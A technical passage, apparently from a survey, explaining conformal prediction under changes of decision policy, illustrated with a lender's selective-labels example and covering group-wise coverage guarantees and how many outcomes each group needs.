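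Taufiq and colleagues instead treat the change of policy as a change in the distribution of outcomes. Their method, conformal off-policy prediction or COPP, gives a calibration case with features x and outcome y the weight

w(x, y) = Σₐ π₁(a | x) P(y | x, a) / Σₐ π₀(a | x) P(y | x, a),

where the sums run over all actions. The numerator is the probability of the outcome under the target policy and the denominator its probability under the logging policy. If 60% of borrowers repay in full on plan 1 and 90% on plan 2, then 66% did so in the records and 75% will under the new policy. A loan repaid in full gets a weight of 0.75/0.66, or about 1.14, and any other loan gets 0.25/0.34, or about 0.74.

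The ratios of the plan probabilities are more extreme, 0.625 for plan 1 and 2.5 for plan 2. COPP's weight is the average of those ratios among logged cases with the same features and outcome, and averaging pulls it towards 1. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) uses the same idea to reduce the variance of estimates of a policy's average outcome.

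COPP has two drawbacks. First, it requires a model of P(y | x, a), the full distribution of outcomes under each action, which is hard to estimate. Second, the new case's weight depends on its unknown outcome, so the threshold is different for every candidate outcome. The COPP experiments therefore tested a grid of 100 values for each new case.

The first experiment used simulated data with one feature and four actions. The logging policy chose three actions with probability 0.3 each and the fourth with probability 0.1, and the feature determined which action was the rare one. The target policy that differed most from the logging policy chose that rare action with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each. With 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, the averages over ten runs were as follows.

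| Method | Coverage | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| COPP | 0.91 | 9.97 |
| COPP with the true weights | 0.90 | 9.59 |
| Unweighted conformal prediction | 0.85 | 9.00 |
| Quantiles of the fitted outcome model, without calibration | 0.87 | 8.33 |
| Union of one set per action | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.94 | 43.12 |

Weighted importance sampling estimates the overall distribution of outcomes under the target policy and takes an interval from that distribution. The interval is very long because it is the same for everyone, regardless of their features. The method would have looked acceptable in a comparison of coverage alone.

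The outcomes in this simulation were normally distributed for each feature value and action, and the fitted model was also normal. The experiment therefore tests COPP in the easy case, where its outcome model has the right form.

The second experiment used Microsoft data on how relevant websites were to users, rated from 0 to 4. The action was to recommend one of five sites. The logging policy picked the classifier's top-ranked site 50% of the time, and the target policies picked it less often, down to 10%. As the shift grew, unweighted coverage rose from 0.91 to 0.96, while COPP's coverage stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Ignoring a change of policy can therefore make the sets too large as well as too small, depending on whether the new policy favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

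Taufiq and colleagues also simulated disappearing overlap with a continuous action, such as a dose. They shifted the target policy's average action away from the logging policy's by up to 2.5 standard deviations. At the largest shifts, the two policies had few actions in common, COPP's estimated weights were badly wrong, and its sets covered less than the 90% target. With the true weights, the sets still reached the target but became conservative, and their mean length grew from 4.73 with no shift to 8.07 at the largest. Poor overlap therefore may not show up as wide sets when the weights are estimated, as it does with the true weights.

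### Selecting cases instead of modelling outcomes

Zhang and colleagues avoid the outcome model by picking out logged cases that look as if the target policy had produced them. They also call their method COPP, but here the name refers only to the method of Taufiq and colleagues.

Selecting logged cases by matching their actions to draws from the target policy generally gives the wrong distribution. This method draws a pseudo-action for each case and keeps the case if the pseudo-action matches the recorded one. An action that was common in the records has more chances to match, so the logging policy still influences the selection. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method gives the right distribution only if the target policy is deterministic or the logging policy chose uniformly.

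Their fix is to draw the pseudo-action with probabilities proportional to π₁(a | x)/π₀(a | x). For the two repayment plans the ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, which become probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Out of 1,000 logged loans, the expected numbers are:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Share on plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Kept with pseudo-actions from the target policy | 400 | 100 | 20% |
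| Kept with the corrected pseudo-actions | 160 | 160 | 50% |

The 320 loans kept in the last row are divided among the plans in the same proportions as under the new policy. In general, some kinds of applicants are more likely to be kept than others, which changes the mix of features. This is ordinary covariate shift, so Zhang and colleagues apply weighted conformal prediction to the kept cases, with weights equal to one over the probability of being kept. These weights depend only on the two policies. If the logging probabilities are known, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size.

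In a simulation with 500 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, the researchers added noise to the outcome model. Weighting on outcomes, as COPP does, then gave less than 90% coverage, while their method reached the target. They also used data from an experiment on two million daily users of a short-video app, in which the company randomly showed some users a pop-up recommending the search function. They learned a new pop-up policy on one half of the data and built prediction sets on the other half, which keeps the policy independent of the calibration data. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%.

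Random selection discards data, and a single selection can be unlucky. One variant keeps every case and weights it by its chance of selection. Another repeats the selection many times, 100 in the simplest simulations, and combines the resulting intervals. Neither solves the problem of repeated decisions, because if each decision keeps 32% of cases, only about 3 of 1,000 remain after five decisions.

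### Which method to choose

| Situation | Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The action is known when the forecaster issues the set | Lei and Candès | Enough logged cases with that action |
| The policy chooses at random among a few actions | Zhang and colleagues | Reliable logging probabilities |
| The policy chooses at random from a continuous range, or few logged cases exist for each action | Taufiq and colleagues | A good model of the outcome distribution |

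Because the approve-everyone policy has a single action, the lender can use the method of Lei and Candès with weights of 2 and 50, which it knows exactly.

The choice between the first and last rows is less clear when data are scarce. Taufiq and colleagues compared their method, COPP, with Lei and Candès's method for policies that always take one fixed action. COPP's coverage varied less between runs, particularly with few calibration cases, because it uses all of them rather than only those with a matching action. To do this, it relies on the outcome model to carry information from one action to another. If the model is wrong, that information is wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the resulting set. A forecaster who knows the logging probabilities weakens the guarantee considerably by making it depend on a model as well.

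### A guarantee for the records in hand

All of these guarantees average over the records that the lender might have collected. The lender has only one set of records, which may by bad luck produce a threshold that is too low for every future applicant. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) limits this risk with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logged data, the resulting sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for new cases, where the forecaster chooses both α and δ.

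1. For each logged case, compute the policy ratio π₁(a | x)/π₀(a | x), and let b be the largest value this ratio can take. Keep the case with probability equal to its ratio divided by b. The kept cases then behave like independent draws under the target policy, and they need no weights.
2. Fit a lower and an upper quantile model on one part of the kept cases. Compute the scores of the other part, which has M cases.
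3. Find the largest k for which a binomial variable with M trials and success probability α is at most k with probability no greater than δ. The threshold is the score at rank M − k. If even k = 0 is too large, the threshold is infinite.

Call a score high if it is at or above the true 1 − α quantile. Each kept case has a high score with probability at least α. The threshold is too low only if at most k of the M scores are high. Step 3 uses the binomial distribution to set k so that this happens with probability at most δ.

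Suppose the lender already has a fitted model and uses all its records for calibration, with α and δ both 0.1. The largest ratio is 50, so it keeps all 20 loans in group B and each loan in group A with probability 2/50. That leaves about 180 loans from A and 200 in total, in the same proportions as the applicants. With M = 200, k is 14 and the threshold is the 186th smallest score. Ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 181st, and the threshold here is five ranks higher to provide the added confidence.

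A guarantee for group B alone requires more loans. The ratio is the same for everyone in B, so the lender keeps all 20 loans. But the chance that none of the 20 scores is high can be as large as 0.9²⁰, about 12%, which exceeds δ, so the set is vacuous. A finite threshold requires at least 22 loans, compared with nine for the marginal guarantee. An older method, which Wan and colleagues take from a 2013 paper by Vovk, gets the same kind of guarantee by adding a safety margin to the target of ordinary split conformal prediction. It would need about 115 loans.

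Wan and colleagues also prove that the method is not needlessly conservative in large samples. If no scores tie, the probability of reaching the target approaches 1 − δ and coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of records grows. Both converge more slowly when b is large.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 cases each, with continuous actions, an 80% target and δ between 0.5 and 0.01. It reached the target in most runs, and the intervals grew only moderately as δ fell. COPP generally fell short of 80%, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had it fit a single normal distribution to outcomes that came from a mixture of two. The test was also easy for their own method. The target policy chose from a narrower range of actions than the logging policy, with the same centre, so the records contained many of the actions the target policy would choose.

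With worse overlap, the rejection step discards much more data, because the largest ratio determines how much is lost for everyone. Suppose a few of the lender's 10,000 applicants had an approval probability of 0.1%. Then b would be 1,000, and the lender would keep about 10 loans in total, too few to give any applicant a finite threshold. Under weighted conformal prediction, only those few applicants would get noticeably wider sets.

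## Giving each group its own guarantee

Weighting the pooled records gives the lender one threshold, q, which satisfies one equation. Write F_A(q) for the share of applicants in group A whose error is at most q, and F_B(q) for the same share in group B. Apart from sampling error, the weighted method picks the q at which

0.9 · F_A(q) + 0.1 · F_B(q) = 0.9.

Coverage of 90% in both groups solves this equation, but so does 93% in A and 63% in B. Which solution the lender gets depends on how well its model predicts in each group.

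Group A mostly determines q because it holds 90% of the weight. Even if the model predicted everyone in B perfectly, q would only drop to about the 89th percentile of the errors in A. The problem isn't visible in the sets, because a new applicant from B still gets a finite set that looks like everyone else's.

### Calibrating inside each group

The obvious remedy is to run weighted conformal prediction separately in each group, as Taufiq and colleagues propose in an appendix.

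1. The lender sorts its calibration loans by group.
2. For a new applicant from group g, it adds up the weights of the loans in g and the applicant's own weight, and ignores all other loans.
3. It turns these weights into shares of that smaller total and finds the threshold as before.

If the lender knows the weights, coverage under the target policy is at least 1 − α in every group, at any sample size. The target population within a group is the overall target population restricted to that group, with every probability multiplied by the same constant so that they sum to 1. The correct weights for the group are therefore the original weights times a constant, which cancels when the lender computes shares. The marginal theorem, applied to the group as if it were the whole population, then gives the group's guarantee.

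The groups may also depend on the outcome. For example, the lender could treat applicants who would default as a group, and its prediction sets would then include default for at least 90% of them. The lender doesn't know which group a new applicant is in, so it tests each possible outcome, repayment or default, against the threshold for the group that outcome would put them in. The prediction set contains every outcome that passes.

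Under the lottery, everyone in B has the same weight, so the weights cancel. The threshold is then the 19th smallest of B's 20 errors, and the sets cover a new member of B with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Some real data have nearly equal weights within each group. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) uses a large US health survey whose designers gave people in the same demographic group roughly equal chances of selection. The selection part of the weight therefore nearly cancels within such a group, but the part that corrects for population changes between survey years does not, because other features can also shift within the group.

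Now suppose that approval in group B depended on whether the applicant could show payslips.

| Group B | With payslips | Without payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Probability of approval | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Expected number of loans | 16 | 4 |
| Weight of each loan | 12.5 | 200 |
| Total weight of the loans | 200 | 800 |

The lender still has 20 loans in B with a total weight of 1,000, but 80% of the loans come from the 20% of applicants with payslips. If it ignores the weights, it again uses the 19th smallest error. Suppose errors are always larger for borrowers without payslips, who hold four of the loans. The sets then cover everyone with payslips but only 3/5 of those without, so coverage in B is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

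With the weights, an applicant without payslips holds 200/1,200 of the total, or 16.7%, and gets a vacuous set. Four-fifths of group B therefore get a set that rules out no outcome. This is correct, because four loans can't support a 90% guarantee for these applicants, but a lender that looked only at its count of 20 loans wouldn't expect it.

The drawback of the method is that it must set each group's threshold using only that group's outcomes. The 4,500 loans in A help train the model, but they can't help set B's threshold.

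### How finely a lender can divide its applicants

In response to the payslip example, the lender might split B in two, and then split each half by income, employer and so on. It can't keep splitting until every applicant is a group of one, because of the impossibility result for guarantees at every feature value. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, credits that result to a 2012 paper by Vovk, and Barber and colleagues studied it further in 2021.

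The reason resembles the argument about two worlds with the same records. Around one applicant's exact features x, we can choose a neighbourhood so small that only one borrower in a million falls inside it. A second population could be the same everywhere else, but with everyone inside the neighbourhood repaying some very different amount y. A sample of 4,520 loans misses the neighbourhood with probability 99.5%, and when it does, the lender can't tell which population it is dealing with. The method has to include y at least 90% of the time in the second population, so it must include y nearly that often in the first. Shrinking the neighbourhood brings that rate up to at least 90%, and the argument works for any y.

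A coverage guarantee is possible for each group in a finite list because each group makes up a fixed share of the population. If the outcomes of everyone in a group B changed, the distribution of the records would change too, and a large enough sample would reveal it. Under selective labels, however, outcomes are recorded only for approved loans, so detecting the change depends on B's share of those loans. If the lender approves nobody in B, the records can't reveal a change in B's outcomes, just as they can't reveal a change at a single point.

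Taufiq and colleagues prove approximate coverage at individual feature values as the data grow without limit. They assume that the forecaster can consistently estimate both the weights and the quantiles of the outcome under the target policy. They call the assumption about quantiles rather strong, which seems right, because the quantiles already give a good prediction set.

### Overlapping groups

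Suppose the lender also wants a guarantee for applicants under 30, some of whom are in A and some in B. It could treat every intersection as a separate group, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 intersections, most of them nearly empty. It could instead calibrate each group separately and give each applicant the widest set from any group they belong to. The proof of Taufiq and colleagues allows this, since widening a set never reduces its coverage, but people who belong to many groups get very wide sets.

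A third approach, which Duchi credits to Jung and colleagues and to Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, fits one threshold function to all the groups at once:

q(x) = θ_A · 1[x in A] + θ_B · 1[x in B] + θ_young · 1[x under 30],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The lender chooses the coefficients by quantile regression. This means minimizing the "pinball loss", which charges 1 − α for each dollar by which a loan's score exceeds its threshold and α for each dollar by which it falls short. At a 90% target, a score $100 above the threshold costs 90 and a score $100 below it costs 10, so the fit settles where about nine scores in ten lie below. To account for selective approval, the lender multiplies each loan's loss by its importance weight.

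The fit gives every group nearly the right weighted coverage on the calibration loans, whether or not the groups overlap. To see why, let W be the total weight of the loans in a group g, M the weight of those scoring above the threshold (the misses), and T the weight of those scoring exactly at it.

1. Raise θ_g by a tiny amount. This raises the threshold for everyone in g. Loans at or below the threshold now cost more, at a rate of α, and the misses cost less, at a rate of 1 − α. At the minimum the total can't fall, so α(W − M) − (1 − α)M ≥ 0, which simplifies to M ≤ αW.
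2. Lower θ_g by a tiny amount. The same reasoning gives M + T ≥ αW.
3. Together, the weighted share of misses M/W is at most α and at least α − T/W. Weighted coverage in the group is therefore at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by at most T/W.
4. A function with d coefficients can generally pass exactly through at most d scores if there are no ties. So T is at most d times the largest weight in the group, and

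excess coverage ≤ d × (largest weight in g) / (total weight of g).

If the loans are unweighted, the right-hand side is d divided by the number of loans in the group, but a single heavily weighted loan can make it too large to be useful. The lender has d = 3.

| Group | Loans | Total weight | Largest weight | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2 | 0.07 points |
| B, approved by lottery at 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 15 points |
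| B, approved according to payslips | 20 | 1,000 | 200 | 60 points |
| B, if the lottery had approved at 0.2 | 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.5 points |

For group A the condition fixes coverage on the calibration loans almost exactly. For B it allows anything from 90% to 100%.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the regression to groups that depend on outcomes as well as features, and to partial membership. For example, a lender that doesn't record ethnicity could use each applicant's estimated probability of belonging to an ethnic group in place of the 0 or 1.

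### From the calibration loans to new applicants

The coverage described so far is for loans that the lender used in the fit. Coverage is slightly lower for new applicants, because the fit adapts to the scores it saw and has no equivalent of the "+1" that accounts for a new case. If the groups don't overlap, the regression finds a separate quantile in each, and in B it may return the 18th smallest of the 20 errors. That threshold covers a new member of B with probability 18/21, or about 86%.

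Duchi found the same problem in simulations with many overlapping groups. The sets fell short of their 90% coverage target, especially with fewer than about ten calibration cases per coefficient. An approximation by Bai and colleagues, derived for normally distributed features, puts the true coverage near 1 − α − (d/n)(1/2 − α), which is 86% with ten calibration cases per coefficient (n = 10d). Duchi reversed this formula to choose a higher fitting level, 94.4% instead of 90% in this example. The correction worked well in the simulations, but there is no proof that it restores the guarantee.

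Gibbs, Cherian and Candès avoid the shortfall by including the new applicant in the regression and refitting for each possible outcome. A randomized version of their method has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group, averaged over calibration samples. Their method requires a new optimization for every applicant, whereas the simpler fit produces one formula that the lender can reuse.

For the simpler fit, Duchi proves what coverage the lender can expect from the one sample it has. Take d groups that don't overlap and n calibration cases, and let P(G) be the probability that a case falls in group G. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nt²), coverage in every group is at least

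1 − α − (4/P(G)) · ( √((d/n) · log(n/d)) + t ).

The error is inversely proportional to the group's probability, and the constants are large. If we set n = 4,520 and d = 2 and leave out t, which would only loosen the bound, it still allows coverage in group A to fall 23 points below the target, despite 4,500 loans. For group B, which supplies 0.4% of the loans, the subtracted term is about 53, and any value above 0.9 makes the bound uninformative.

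Duchi then derives a sharper bound, which also allows overlapping groups. Its leading error term is a constant times

√( α · (d log n + t) / (n · P(G)) ).

Since n · P(G) is the expected number of calibration cases in the group, the error now shrinks with the square root of the group's own count. Four times as many loans in B would halve the error. Duchi doesn't give the constant, so a lender can't convert the bound into a percentage. The method is still about as good as possible, because a lower bound by Areces and colleagues matches Duchi's bound up to a logarithmic factor.

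These theorems assume an unweighted fit to cases drawn from the population that the guarantee is for, so they don't directly cover the lender's weighted loss. But Duchi's results also bound the error in *weighted* coverage, for any non-negative weight function that the regression can build from its features. The lender can therefore multiply each group indicator by the importance weight and fit with an unweighted loss. More generally, Bairaktari and colleagues note that the guarantee carries over to a new distribution if the ratio between the new and old distributions is among the functions in the regression.

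The balance between hits and misses is then the same as in the derivation above, but the threshold in each group is now proportional to the importance weight. An applicant with a weight of 200 therefore gets a threshold 16 times as high as one in the same group with a weight of 12.5, for no good reason. Adding the plain indicators would fix this but would double the number of coefficients.

With known, bounded weights, the count n · P(G) in the sharper bound becomes the group's total weight divided by its largest weight. For B, this is 1,000/50 = 20 under the lottery, which equals the number of loans, and 1,000/200 = 5 under the payslip rule. The rejection step of Wan and colleagues would also keep about 20 of B's loans under the lottery and 5 under the payslip rule, and Duchi's theorems apply to the kept loans without modification.

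If a group has no loans, its indicator is zero throughout the calibration data, and every value of its coefficient fits equally well. This failure is easy to miss because the software still returns some value, which gives the lender a finite threshold for a group it has never observed. Calibrating within the group would have given an infinite threshold.

### Bins of equal approval probability

When approval probabilities vary within a group, cutting the group into feature-based bins and running the ordinary method in each doesn't generally remove the need for weights. For example, if all of B is one bin under the payslip rule, the approved applicants mostly have payslips and the rejected ones mostly don't, so approval helps predict repayment within the bin. Ignorability therefore fails given only the bin, even though it holds given the exact features.

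Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization*, bin people by the logging probability itself. They rely on Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 result that, among people with exactly the same chance of approval, the approved are a random sample, however much those people differ in other ways. Ignorability therefore holds given that chance alone. Real probabilities rarely match exactly, so Lee and colleagues group those that are close. If p is the probability of approval, bin k contains everyone whose odds p/(1 − p) lie between (1 + ε)^k and (1 + ε)^(k+1). With ε = 0.1, the odds within a bin differ by less than 10%.

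Their method, pro-CP, builds sets for the missing outcomes, which for the lender are the amounts that rejected applicants would have repaid.

1. The lender assigns every applicant, approved or rejected, to a bin.
2. It gives each bin a probability equal to the bin's share of all rejected applicants. This is the chance that a rejected applicant picked at random comes from that bin.
3. It spreads each bin's probability evenly over everyone in the bin. An approved applicant's portion goes at their score, and a rejected applicant's portion goes at infinity.
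4. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the resulting distribution.

If the lender knows the logging probabilities, average coverage over rejected applicants is at least 1 − α − ε, given the bins and who was approved. The proof shows that outcomes within a bin remain almost exchangeable given who was approved. Replacing them with exactly exchangeable outcomes changes the probability of any event by at most ε.

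To guarantee 90% coverage, Lee and colleagues suggest splitting the 10% miscoverage allowance, for example into α = 0.08 and ε = 0.02. A smaller ε requires narrower bins, and therefore more of them. If approval probabilities run from 0.5% to 50%, ε = 0.1 takes about 56 bins and ε = 0.02 about 270. If a lender has only 20 loans in a group, most of that group's bins will be empty.

Step 3 also causes trouble when most outcomes are missing. Under the original lottery there are two bins, and the lender rejected half of A and 98% of B, so about 59% of the probability is placed at infinity and every set is vacuous. To fix this, Lee and colleagues split the rejected applicants into small batches and combine each batch with all the approved loans. With batches of one, the method becomes ordinary split conformal prediction inside the applicant's bin, so each bin has its own guarantee, again reduced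 by ε. With larger batches, the guarantee is only an average over the rejected applicants in the batch, so coverage can be low in one bin if it is high enough in others.

The bins also don't match groups that anyone would name, because two applicants can share a 2% chance of approval for unrelated reasons. In one of the paper's simulations, the bins mix distant feature values whose outcomes have very different spreads. To get a guarantee for B, the lender has to make the bins within B. The payslip rule then produces one bin with 16 loans and one with 4, and applicants in the smaller bin get vacuous sets, as they did with weights.

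Using estimated probabilities weakens the theorem's guarantee quickly, because the loss in guaranteed coverage depends on the largest error for any applicant. With nominal coverage of 90% and ε = 0.1, errors of up to 5% in the estimated odds lower the guarantee from 80% to about 69%.

In simulations, the method does better than this worst case. With an 80% target and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees 70% coverage, but coverage given the bins stayed above 80% in all 500 trials. Weighted conformal prediction, which guarantees only marginal coverage, fell below 80% in some trials and had narrower sets.

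Lee and colleagues also used data from JOBS II, a study of 1,285 job seekers, 879 of whom attended a job-skills workshop. The aim was to predict how non-attendees would have scored on a later measure of depression if they had attended. Nobody can check such predictions, so the researchers worked only with attendees. They trained the model on 379 of them and hid about 22% of the outcomes among the other 500, using a known formula based on features. The table gives averages over 500 repetitions with an 80% target. The second method, pro-CP2, limits the average *square* of the share of misses, which penalizes runs with unusually low coverage.

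| Method | Mean coverage | Runs with at least 80% coverage | Mean of the median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| pro-CP, known probabilities | 83.9% | 83.8% | 1.45 |
| pro-CP, estimated probabilities | 86.7% | 95.0% | 1.55 |
| pro-CP2, known probabilities | 89.8% | 99.8% | 1.79 |
| pro-CP2, estimated probabilities | 92.7% | 100% | 1.92 |

The estimated probabilities did no harm here, but the test was much easier than the lender's problem, where 98% of the outcomes in B are missing. The results are also for overall coverage, without a breakdown by bin or demographic group, so they provide little evidence about whether any particular group was well covered.

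### Guaranteeing an average of the groups

If a group has too few outcomes for a useful guarantee of its own, the lender can still offer a better guarantee than marginal coverage. In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) guarantee the average of the groups' coverage rates, counting each group equally regardless of size. Their groups are sets of labels, such as plant species, but they adapted the argument from earlier work on groups defined by features, so it also applies to the lender when approval is random within each group.

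If the two groups' coverage rates average 90%, B's can't fall below 80%, even if A is fully covered. The method gives A's loans half the total weight and B's the other half, and uses one threshold for everyone. It also raises the target by the largest weight on any single loan. Each of B's 20 loans has a weight of 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the lender calibrates at 92.5% instead of 90%.

In the earlier worst case, where every error in B exceeds every error in A, group A supplies the first 50% of the weight and 17 loans from B supply another 42.5%. The threshold is therefore the 17th smallest error in B, which covers a new member of B with probability 17/21, or about 81%, up from 4.8% under the pooled weights. Everyone in A gets larger sets as a result, because the same threshold applies to them and is larger than any error in their own group.

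## How many outcomes a group needs

Whether group B's 20 loans are enough depends on whether the lender wants, for example, a prediction set that isn't vacuous, a threshold whose actual coverage it can rely on, or evidence that its existing sets cover the group. Suppose first that everyone in B has the same 2% chance of approval, so the weights within the group cancel.

### From a finite threshold to a reliable one

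Avoiding a vacuous set takes the fewest loans: nine at a 90% target, as before, and in general at least 1/α − 1.

| Coverage target | Loans needed for a finite threshold | Applicants in B who yield that many on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 |

A finite threshold can still give poor coverage, because the conformal guarantee is only an average over possible samples. Once the lender computes a threshold from its 20 loans, the coverage of its sets in B is fixed but unknown. Angelopoulos and Bates, crediting Vovk, give the distribution of this coverage across samples. If no scores tie, it is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 20 loans and a 90% target, this is Beta(19, 2), with a mean of 90.5% and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

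The chance of a bad sample follows from a short binomial calculation. The threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 errors. Coverage is below 80% exactly when that error lies below the 80th percentile of all errors in B, which means that at least 19 of the 20 errors lie below it. Each does so with probability 0.8, so the chance is

20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 6.9%.

By the same calculation, coverage is below 90% in 39% of samples. With only nine loans, the threshold is the largest error, so coverage falls below 80% with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%.

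Angelopoulos and colleagues put the variance of coverage at α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the spread takes about four times as many loans. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) found that with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors had coverage below 90% and about 10% had coverage below 86%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider good enough for most purposes. The lender would need 50,000 applicants in B to get 1,000 cases.

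Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues work on engineering models, where data for a single region of an aircraft's surface, for example, may be scarce and expensive. They propose a PAC guarantee, under which coverage falls below a chosen minimum in only a small share of samples, such as 5%. With 20 loans and 95% confidence, the usual threshold guarantees only 78% coverage in B. Using the largest of the 20 errors as the threshold raises this to 86%. To guarantee 90%, the lender needs 29 loans, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 5%.

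### Checking existing sets

Suppose the lender already has a threshold and wants to certify, from fresh loans, that its sets cover at least 90% of group B. Certifying this with 95% confidence means that if true coverage is below 90%, the sets pass the check at most 5% of the time. The check that needs the fewest loans passes the sets only if every fresh repayment falls inside its set. At 90% coverage, this happens for n loans with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the lender again needs 29 loans to bring that probability below 5%.

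At a 2% approval rate, 1,450 applicants in B yield 29 loans on average, but the lottery will often produce fewer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 29 loans, the lender needs about 1,900 applicants in B. Since B is a tenth of the population, this means about 19,000 applicants overall.

This check also rejects most good sets. If true coverage is 95%, all 29 repayments are hits only 23% of the time. A check that allows some misses rejects fewer good sets but requires more loans.

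| Misses allowed | Fresh loans needed | Chance of passing if true coverage is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The lender can't certify 90% coverage with its 20 loans. Even if all 20 were hits, it could certify only 86%, and only if it had set the threshold without using any of those loans.

### A limit on every method

A better test might need fewer loans, but every test needs some minimum number. Suppose the lender's sets cover either 90% or 80% of group B, with everything else the same. The lender wants a test that passes the sets at least 95% of the time if coverage is 90%, and at most 5% of the time if it is 80%.

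The limit comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observation provides, on average, for one distribution over another. For two coverage rates p and q it is

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

1. A hit is 9/8 times as likely in the first world as in the second, and a miss is half as likely. In the first world, one repayment therefore provides 0.9 · ln(9/8) + 0.1 · ln(1/2) = 0.0367 units of evidence on average.
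2. The exact amounts repaid add nothing if the errors among hits have the same distribution in both worlds, and likewise for misses. Since the limit concerns the hardest case, we can choose the worlds to be like this.
3. A rejected applicant provides no evidence. An applicant in B therefore provides 0.02 × 0.0367 = 0.00073 units on average.
4. The verdict depends only on the records, so it can't distinguish the worlds better than the records do. The total evidence must be at least the divergence between the chances of passing in the two worlds, KL(0.95, 0.05) = 2.65.
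5. Dividing gives 2.65/0.0367, or about 72 loans, and 2.65/0.00073, or about 3,600 applicants.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a lemma for experiments that choose among several options, and step 4 is a special case of it. The lemma also covers rules that decide when to stop as the data arrive, and under such a rule the average number of loans must be at least 72. A test that counts the misses in a fixed-size sample needs about 135 loans. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can come close to 72 on average when only two coverage rates are possible.

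For a general logging probability π₀, gap Δ and error rate δ, the number of applicants must be at least

KL(1 − δ, δ) / (π₀ · KL(1 − α, 1 − α − Δ)).

When the gap Δ is small, the second divergence is close to Δ²/(2α(1−α)), so the requirement grows in proportion to 1/(π₀Δ²). Halving the approval probability π₀ doubles the requirement, and halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

| Coverage rates to tell apart | Loans | Applicants at 50% approval | Applicants at 2% approval |
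|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 72 | 140 | 3,600 |
| 90% and 85% | 243 | 490 | 12,200 |
| 90% and 88% | 1,330 | 2,700 | 66,500 |

A better predictive model doesn't change these numbers, because the limit depends only on how often the sets contain the true outcome. The 4,500 loans in group A don't help either, unless the lender assumes something about how coverage in A relates to coverage in B.

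### Several groups at once

If the lender checks 20 groups separately at 95% confidence and the sets fall short in all of them, it should expect up to one false certificate. To have 95% confidence in all its certificates together, it can divide the 5% error allowance by 20. Each group then needs n hits in a row with 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which raises the number of loans from 29 to 57. At a 2% approval rate, 57 loans require about 2,850 applicants per group.

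The number of outcomes each group needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show that this growth is unavoidable in a related problem. The task is to set a separate threshold for each of K classes in a new population. The researchers start with labelled data from an old population and unlabelled cases from the new one, and can acquire labels for the new cases. The classes are possible outcomes rather than groups of applicants, but the number of labels needed is counted in much the same way.

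Since infinite thresholds would be valid without any labels, Han and colleagues require every threshold to be valid and also within a distance ε of the smallest valid one. Their bounds, for a fixed confidence level and small ε, are:

- about ε⁻² · log K labels per class, if every class gets the same number;
- about K · ε⁻² · log K labels in total.

These growth rates leave out constants. The upper bound requires scores to be reasonably common just above each correct threshold, because otherwise a small error in coverage could mean a large error in the threshold. The lower bound holds even with unlimited old data and unlabelled cases. The log K appears because the chance that a class with m labels gets a wrong threshold is roughly exp(−C · ε² · m), for some constant C. To keep the expected number of wrong thresholds small across K classes, m must grow with log K. The proof only covers the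 case where researchers fix the number of labels per class in advance, so choosing labels adaptively might require fewer.

Their threshold-setting procedure uses the same binomial calculation as the PAC guarantee. Each class needs at least log(δ/(2K))/log(1 − α) labels, rounded up, to get a finite threshold. With 20 classes, this is 64 labels per class instead of 57, because half of the error allowance is used to ensure that coverage isn't far above the target. One of their datasets has 60 classes of human action, so it needs 74 labels per class.

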